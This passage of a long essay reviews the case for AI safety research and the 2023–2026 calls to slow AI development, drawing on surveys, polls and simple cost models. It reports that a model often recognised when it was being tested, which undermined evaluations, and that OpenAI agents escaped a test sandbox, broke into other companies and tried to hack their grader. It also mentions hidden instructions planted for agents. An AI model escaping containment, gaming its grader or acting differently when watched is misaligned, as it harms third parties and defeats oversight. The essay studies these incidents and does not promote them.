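Most of the documents recommend more research on making AI systems safe, whether the danger they discuss is lost jobs, weapons or loss of control. They rely mainly on six arguments. These have different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept another. For example, someone who thinks AI could never cause human extinction has no reason to insure against it, but may still want more reliable systems today.

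### Large gains that depend on avoiding failures

The 2015 open letter contains the most optimistic argument:

1. AI could bring very large benefits.
2. People will enjoy those benefits only if they avoid certain failures.
3. Research can help them do so.
4. Research on avoiding the failures is therefore worthwhile.

Russell and colleagues spell out the benefits but hardly defend the second step of the argument, which requires a failure bad enough to deprive people of those benefits. Human extinction would be such a failure, because nobody would be left to enjoy them. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) relies on the extinction version of the argument.

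Some documents also justify safety research as a way to keep the public from rejecting AI. In their longer agenda, Russell and colleagues quote the computer scientists Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni, who predicted that society "will reject autonomous agents" unless people have a credible way to make them safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) is partly based on the same idea, and describes doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a barrier to their adoption. More than 100 specialists from 13 countries contributed to this document, the second edition of the Consensus.

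But their own figures show that adoption can grow quickly while safety problems remain. Revenues from the most advanced models rose by over 400 per cent in a year, while safety incidents now affect millions of users. Companies may hesitate to let an agent handle payments, but many people will use a chatbot that sometimes makes things up. The argument therefore works for failures that would end or prevent the benefits, but it doesn't show how much to spend on avoiding them.

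### Starting before the danger is certain

Hard research problems take years to solve, and a danger may arrive soon after everyone agrees that it is real. Researchers should therefore start while the danger is still uncertain. If a solution takes ten years and they wait for agreement that comes only two years before the danger arrives, they will finish eight years too late.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) rely heavily on the argument that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its 25 authors include Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They note that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that "for AI, decades could be too long". The argument is plausible for research, which costs little compared with the damage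 from a catastrophe, but harder to defend for measures that would delay useful systems.

Russell and colleagues argued in 2015 that experts should not dismiss the danger with confidence. They note that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". These examples show that a leading expert's dismissal proves little, but not that such dismissals are usually wrong, because Russell and colleagues picked two famous mistakes. Experts have also correctly dismissed many impossible ideas, such as perpetual motion machines.

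A bigger problem is that early research may prepare for the wrong kind of system. The grants that followed the 2015 letter included too little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's most advanced models. The economist Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a laboratory should usually do more of its safety research early. In his model, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so gaining it sooner protects people for longer. But this assumes that the knowledge stays useful. A method for controlling one kind of system may be useless for the next, though experienced researchers can move between them.

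By 2026 the argument from uncertainty mattered less, because some of the problems had already appeared. For example, Casper and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found that Claude 4.6 often recognised when it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not reliably show how well aligned the model was.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Russell and colleagues compare safety research to home insurance, arguing that a modest premium is sensible even though most houses never burn down, because a fire would be so costly.

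The comparison leaves out an important premise. An insurer pays after the fire, whereas research helps only if it makes the fire less likely or less damaging. In that respect it is more like a smoke alarm, and the owner needs to know whether the alarm works. The full argument is:

1. There is a small chance that AI will cause an enormous loss.
2. Research would reduce that chance.
3. The reduction, multiplied by the size of the loss, is worth more than the research costs.
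4. Society should therefore pay for the research.

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, supplies numbers for an example. When American government agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at about 10 million dollars. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If research removes only a fraction f of the risk, its value per person is

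0.01 × f × 10,000,000 dollars

Suppose the research costs 1,000 dollars per person. It breaks even if f is 0.01, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. If the risk falls only to 0.999 per cent, the research is worth 100 dollars per person and each person loses 900. If the research speeds up dangerous AI and raises the risk to 1.01 per cent, it does 1,000 dollars' worth of harm to each person, on top of the 1,000 dollars spent. The threatened loss is the same in all three cases, so its size alone can't justify the spending.

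The main scenario in Jones's full model starts from a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Even unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk, and spending a whole year's economic output would remove a quarter. The best level of spending is still 15.8 per cent of output every year, without counting future generations. It rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population.

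Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main scenario, lowering the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes spending pointless, even with the other inputs unchanged. Jones chose the ranges himself, so the one-third figure is not the probability that safety spending would be a waste. His model also covers any spending that reduces the risk, so it doesn't show that research is the best use of the money.

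Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar figure. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even using the lowest risk estimate among AI experts. But they compare risky AI with a future in which a good outcome is certain. Their 10 per cent is therefore what complete safety would be worth, and no research programme can guarantee complete safety.

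This kind of calculation can also give an impression of precision when its inputs are guesses. The American judge Richard Posner once used it to assess a particle collider that, according to some people, might destroy the Earth. He put the benefits at 2.1 billion dollars, the costs at 1.7 billion, the chance of catastrophe over ten years at one in a million, and the cost of extinction at 500 trillion. In billions of dollars, the result is

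2.1 − 1.7 − 500,000 / 1,000,000 = −0.1

so the collider was not worth running. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of such risks, points out that Posner's figure for the yearly benefits came "out of the air". It then uses a different and equally arbitrary value for a human life, which reduces the cost of extinction to about 180 trillion dollars. With that number, the collider produces a gain of 0.22 billion.

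There is much more evidence about the size of the risk from AI, which thousands of researchers have estimated, than about how far safety research would reduce it. The 2025 Delphi panel expected "pragmatic mitigations" to lower the chance of catastrophe considerably, but these included every cost-effective measure companies and governments might take, so the forecast doesn't show how much research alone would help.

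### Safety and capability budgets

Bengio and colleagues also argue that safety research is neglected. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, while companies spend heavily on making systems more capable. They add that most safety problems won't disappear as models get bigger, so researchers have to work on them directly. They conclude that large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

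The share of publications that concern safety is a poor measure of the share of money spent on it. Companies may publish their safety research and keep their best methods for improving capabilities secret, in which case even 3 per cent would overstate the share of their spending that goes to safety. On the other hand, engineers who make a product more reliable may never write a paper about it.

A small share can also be enough. Cities spend far less on fire brigades than on buildings, and few people think they should spend equal amounts. The case for spending more depends on whether the next dollar would do more good in safety research than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think so, mainly that little work exists on many of the problems, but they don't derive the figure of a third from any estimate of what the research would achieve. Their third would pay for work on bias,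 tests for dangerous capabilities, and defences against cyberattacks and influence operations, as well as for alignment.

Promises about shares need careful reading too. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the total is eight times as large after 18 months. A fifth of the original amount is then only

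20% / 8 = 2.5%

of what the company has.

Gan models how giving safety research a larger share of computing power might affect customers and the chance of catastrophe. A laboratory starts by putting 50 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. After 18 months it reaches AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If a regulator makes the laboratory move computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51 per cent and customers lose about two months' worth of services. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

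These numbers come from a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they are not evidence that safety research works that well. The model is more useful for comparing sources of computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. In the main scenario, taking it from customers does less harm if they can use the freed computing power as soon as the development work ends. If they can't, a delay harms them less, and some of the computing power should come from capability research as well.

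### Competition between developers

Even if more safety research would be good for everyone, companies may not pay for it. The argument has three premises:

1. Safety research protects many people besides the company that pays for it.
2. That company bears the whole cost and may fall behind its rivals.
3. Companies mostly spend money where they expect to benefit themselves.

AI companies bear only part of the damage their systems cause, so they will do too little safety research unless governments pay for it or require it. Suppose a project costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion in expected damage, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the company. Society gains $900 million from the project, but the company loses $50 million, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will reject it.

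Bengio and colleagues warn that without strong rules, developers may cut corners on safety and leave society to deal with the consequences. Jones calls these side effects "huge" and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about cooperation. They describe much research on managing risk as an "area of mutual interest" and point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. An accident at one AI company can turn the public against all of them, so each has a reason to share a good test for dangerous capabilities. This weakens the claim that sharing always helps a rival and hurts the company that shares. But each company would still prefer another to pay for the test.

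The argument also supports regulation at least as much as research. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For example, they consider the science of removing child sexual abuse material from training data comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is that some developers have not adopted it, which more research would not fix. Russell stressed in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the *Science* paper calls for "strict regulation by governments" rather than codes of conduct written by the industry.

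### Benefits for today's systems

The last argument, which doesn't depend on any forecast, is that research on the failures of present AI systems is useful now and will remain useful if the systems become dangerous, because future systems will probably fail in some of the same ways. Russell and colleagues used the same four headings for short-term and long-term research partly to show that the two are continuous. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions.

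Attackers sometimes hide instructions in documents for AI agents to read. A method that stops agents from obeying those instructions protects a company's files today and might later protect a power grid from a far more capable agent.

Only some safety research is also useful for today's systems, however. The 2015 agenda also includes the question of how a program could prove that its rewritten successor is trustworthy, and an answer would not help with current products such as robot vacuum cleaners. Researchers who present all safety work as useful today may find it hard to justify work of this kind.

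The argument from competition is also in tension with the case for public funding. If research improves a product, the developer can profit from it and has a reason to pay for it, so the work with the clearest commercial benefits needs public money least. Governments can add more by funding work that nobody can easily sell, such as testing whether attackers could retrain a freely downloadable model to help them make weapons.

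### How many researchers agree

ESPAI asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, and defines this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable.

| Year | Respondents | Want it prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 2022 and 2023 could be. The trend is also harder to interpret because respondents were comparing against current levels of safety research. If safety research grew after 2016, the later respondents wanted an increase on top of a larger amount.

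Grace and colleagues gave everyone four examples of safety research. In 2023 they gave half of the respondents a fifth, about bias in AI, which made no difference to the answers. The question does not mention a cost. People may want more safety research and still object if the money comes from their own projects, so the 70 per cent does not show support for spending a third of all budgets on it.

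The survey also summarises Russell's King Midas argument about alignment. In 2023, 41 per cent of respondents called the problem it describes very important, and another 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Thirty-six per cent said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21 per cent said it was much harder.

Survey respondents did not generally think working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other problems. They seem to accept that alignment is important and difficult but not that it is urgent, which is what the argument for starting early is meant to show. Some may believe that nobody can solve the problem before seeing the systems, but the survey didn't ask for reasons. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more urgent than those in 2016 did, and the latest answers are now three years old.

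### Present harms, faster progress and resilience

One objection is that research on speculative dangers takes attention and money from harms that people already suffer. O'Donovan and colleagues write that the field of AI safety has prioritised long-term risks over more immediate ones that affect people unequally. They want researchers and policymakers to focus on risks that already worry the public.

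Bengio and colleagues reply that addressing present harms and long-term risks is "not a question of either/or". They are right that extra money for long-term safety could come from capability research instead of from work on discrimination. But a charity with a fixed budget has to choose, because a grant for studying deceptive superintelligence can't also pay for an audit of hiring software. To show that long-term safety research has crowded out work on present harms, critics would need evidence that funding for that work fell, or grew more slowly, because funding for long-term safety rose.

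Another objection is that safety research speeds up AI development. If doubts about reliability are holding back AI agents, as Casper and colleagues report, then research that makes agents reliable will also increase sales and investment. More capable systems may then arrive sooner and leave less time to solve the remaining problems. In Gan's model, a laboratory loses little by committing to a fixed share of safety research before it knows how well the research works, but this changes if the research also advances capability. A regulator would also struggle to distinguish safety research from capability research.

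*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* accepts that it is very hard to forecast whether a line of research will increase risk, but suggests that researchers may still be able to steer their work in safer directions. For example, they could favour projects that make systems easier to inspect but no better at their tasks. Such projects would speed up development less, but would also lose some of the support that comes from improving today's products.

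Some critics doubt that alignment research can succeed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of what else its resources could achieve. Bengio and colleagues say they don't know whether technical work can solve the safety problems in time. They add that if safety remains too difficult, governments will need "extreme governance measures". Even failed research could therefore be useful, because governments would learn from it that they can't rely on a technical solution.

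Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want society to rely less on safe models and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so some people will misuse them whatever the leading developers do. They favour a mixture of defences in which alignment is "only one part", and call resilience the most neglected part, which "must become central". They also announce their own research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the case for it. Their view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species.

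The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes resilience a fourth main heading, beside assessment, development and control, because safeguards on AI models can't prevent all misuse. Casper and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Better safeguards on other companies' models don't stop an attacker who has done this, but a hospital that has repaired its software is harder to attack.

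Bengio and colleagues reply that sufficiently capable AI systems will eventually get past any defences that people build. Society would then need AI systems to defend it, and could rely on them only if researchers had learned to make them safe and aligned. This is a good reason to keep funding alignment, but it concerns systems more capable than those most attackers have today. Hospitals and power companies need better defences before attackers get such systems. Bengio and colleagues include resilience in the research that would receive a third of all budgets under their proposal, but they don't specify what share it should get.

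## Do experts want AI development slowed?

The people who signed the first open letter of 2015 asked only for more safety research, which does not require anyone to build AI more slowly. Those who signed the second wanted a ban only on certain weapons. Since 2023, researchers, and later the staff of AI companies, have signed statements about the pace of AI development.

### Five statements

| Date | Request | Addressed to | Among the signatories |
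|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months | Laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refuse | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| September 2025 | Agree on international "red lines" by the end of 2026 | Governments | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, AI researchers |
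| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody in particular | Hinton, Bengio, public figures from left and right |
| July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies |

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter, but no leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" then because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research,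 but the signatories also wanted laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules with independent audits. That work did not require better models, and Amodei's own plan now begins with outside evaluators.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 contains no specific request, which helps explain why the heads of three leading laboratories could sign it while their companies went on training larger models. The first AI Safety Summit followed in November, though it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed.

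The September 2025 call for red lines asks governments to agree, by the end of this month, on uses or behaviours of AI that no country would allow. It leaves governments to choose the red lines, so a government could support the call without giving up anything it was already doing. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked "the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of development.

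The October 2025 statement goes furthest, but it sets no thresholds for meeting its conditions. For example, some people would read ESPAI's 5 per cent median for extinction or disempowerment as broad agreement that advanced AI is safe, and others would read it as the opposite. In a dispute over the statement's value described by the AI Safety Newsletter, policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it did not explain how a moratorium would work and that one would be difficult to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a public consensus motivates people to work out those details. *Pacing the Frontier* is fairly consistent with Alexander's account because its signatories ask for the missing tools, but most of them had a more immediate reason to sign.

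### Why company employees asked for a brake

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that society may need the option to slow AI development, because AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. The paper adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody has yet built the tools for doing it together.

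The signatories want the option of a slowdown but stop short of calling for one. This wording attracted people with quite different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI endorsed the effort more cautiously. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's view that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI co-founder who later left the company, agreed with the aim but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

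According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favoured a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic asked laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors.

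A week before the employees published their statement, OpenAI disclosed a serious accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden".

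Fortune (2026) calls the statement striking for an industry under such commercial pressure. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. A later copy of the statement lists 1,386 names.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) argues that executives and researchers who make such remarks think they cannot safely slow the race on their own, so they ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

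Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams quotes his statement that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders can't verify that claim, but others soon spoke publicly. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

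In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been helping to build its successors since about the summer, which has made progress drastically faster. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program grading their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would count as a catastrophe on the Delphi panel's scale. This warning is unusually testable because the period ends in September 2027.

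His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
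3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent it on alignment. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Their support doesn't yet bind their companies to anything, so it is easier to give than Anthropic's commitment to the first step.

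DeepTech's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 22 scholars, including Hinton and Bengio, warn that a year of AI progress could happen in five weeks, which would be about ten times the present speed.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea within days, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). He accepted that the government could set some guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. China also objected, calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

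Trump fears that a slowdown would let China catch up, while the Chinese phrase suggests Beijing fears that a slowdown would keep China behind. Amodei's essay makes that fear reasonable. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", which may reassure Washington but gives Beijing little reason to join.

The American public mostly agrees with the researchers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the president's main reason for developing AI quickly.

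Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results vary partly because the questions were worded differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three quarters of the 2,000 adults polled wanted strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure deserves more caution than one from a neutral pollster.

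### What researchers say in surveys

AI researchers were much more divided when surveyed about the speed of AI progress. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, ESPAI asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Only about 5 per cent chose "much slower".

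Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the most common objection to slowing down, that rivals would carry on. Those who preferred faster progress must have had another reason, presumably the benefits. The result is also consistent with 70 per cent of respondents in the same survey wanting more priority for safety research, since a person can want both faster progress and more safety research.

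The UCL survey in the summer of 2024 used a stronger statement, "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew reports that about four in ten researchers disagreed and 29 per cent agreed, which leaves about three in ten who did neither. Someone who is content with the present speed should also disagree with this statement, so disagreement does not amount to support for a slowdown.

In the same survey, only 1.6 per cent of those who named their greatest worry mentioned the speed of development, while 1.0 per cent worried that progress might stall. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable were much more likely to want the fastest possible development. These researchers also worried more about alignment and extinction, so belief in powerful AI seems to lead some people to favour speed and others caution.

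Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source. This would make the pace of development harder to control, because while a government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

These surveys predate the incidents and warnings of 2026, so opinion may have shifted a good deal since. The 2025 interviews about automated AI research recorded serious concern, but included only 25 people. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which remedies they find promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but expresses hope for some unexpected agreement between the two countries. Such a survey would be more useful than another question about the speed of development, because a negotiated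 slowdown also requires conditions for ending it.

### Can anyone slow down alone?

Axios compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each earns 5. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. If both race, each earns 2. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does (8 rather than 5, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and each earns 2, when each could have earned 5 if both had slowed down.

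This version leaves out the danger. Suppose a disaster would cost each company 100, and that the chance of one rises by 5 percentage points if anybody races. The expected loss from racing is then

0.05 × 100 = 5

for both companies, including one that holds back. Subtracting it gives these results for the first company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows down | 5 | −5 |
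| First company races | 3 | −3 |

The company now does best by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is slowing down or racing. Both companies can therefore keep to a slower pace, but only while they trust each other. Evaluators inside both companies would help to create that trust. But if racing adds only 1 point to the risk, a company that races alone earns 7 and the original dilemma returns. In this example, that happens when the added risk is below 3 points, a threshold well within the range of experts' estimates. People who disagree about the danger may therefore also disagree about whether an agreement could hold.

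In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses how a party might decide whether to let AI systems start improving themselves while a rival faces the same decision. He also argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, which would mean that the numbers in any payoff table for this decision are guesses.

One objection to a slowdown is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States gives up part of its lead and the world remains exposed to the danger. Supporters of a slowdown largely accept this, so they ask for an international effort. They can also argue that a lead of some months allows a modest slowdown even without a treaty. But compliance would be hard to verify. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert suggests that getting companies and countries to slow down could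 be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

### The price of delay

A slowdown would also delay benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Suppose such cures would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half of all deaths worldwide, and that a slowdown delays them by one year. It would then save more of the people alive today than it costs if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

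30 million / 8 billion = 0.375%

To justify the trade, an extra year would have to reduce the risk by 0.375 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent need only believe that the year would remove about a twenty-seventh of it. At 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median in 2022, the year would have to remove almost all of the risk.

The calculation may overstate the harm of delay, since new cures rarely reach everyone at once and LEAP's forecasters expect much slower gains in health. It also assumes that the extra time makes AI safer, which favors delay. If a rival keeps racing, or researchers spend the year on other things, patients wait longer for cures with no gain in safety. Pacing might also delay medicine less than the example assumes, because researchers could keep using existing models while developers held back new ones.

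### Who would write the rules?

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone has to slow down, the leading company gains because its rivals find it harder to catch up. Rules that require large safety departments would also burden small competitors more than big ones.

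Some evidence suggests the motive isn't purely commercial. Altman and Musk also welcomed the proposal, even though Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI, and the employees who signed in July work for several competing companies. Amodei's plan would put outsiders inside his own company, and he wants governments to require the same of others. But even a partly commercial motive would justify Karpf's concern. Companies could be right about the danger and still propose limits that suit them, so governments should take the warning seriously and write the rules themselves. Governments should also define which advances are worth slowing, because each company will prefer a definition that spares its own products.

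### What signatures can show

*Pacing the Frontier* establishes that concern about automated AI research reaches the top of the leading companies, since even one senior signatory is enough to show this. It also shows that the subject has become more respectable. In a June 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the right to raise concerns about risk. The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous and that the group complained of confidentiality agreements. Two years later, employees could publicly sign *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their own chief executive or chief scientist.

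However, that support makes an individual signature weaker evidence of the signer's views. People who criticise an employer against its wishes probably feel strongly, because they are taking a risk. That risk is much smaller when the boss heads the list of signatories, and employees may even feel some pressure to sign.

A joint statement doesn't show what share of people agree with it. The 1,171 signatories would be 23 per cent of the employees who saw the statement and could have signed it if there were 5,000 of them, but 6 per cent if there were 20,000. The rise to 1,386 names doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because people who already agreed may have signed later and opponents had no list to join.

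A large number of signatures is even less informative about the views of AI researchers as a whole, most of whom do not work for these companies. Signatories choose themselves, while ESPAI and the UCL team chose whom to invite and gave everyone the same answer options. Those surveys have low response rates, but they include people who want faster progress, who slightly outnumbered those who wanted slower progress in 2023. To find out whether that has changed, researchers would have to repeat the 2023 question with the same wording and, ideally, include a separate random sample of company employees.
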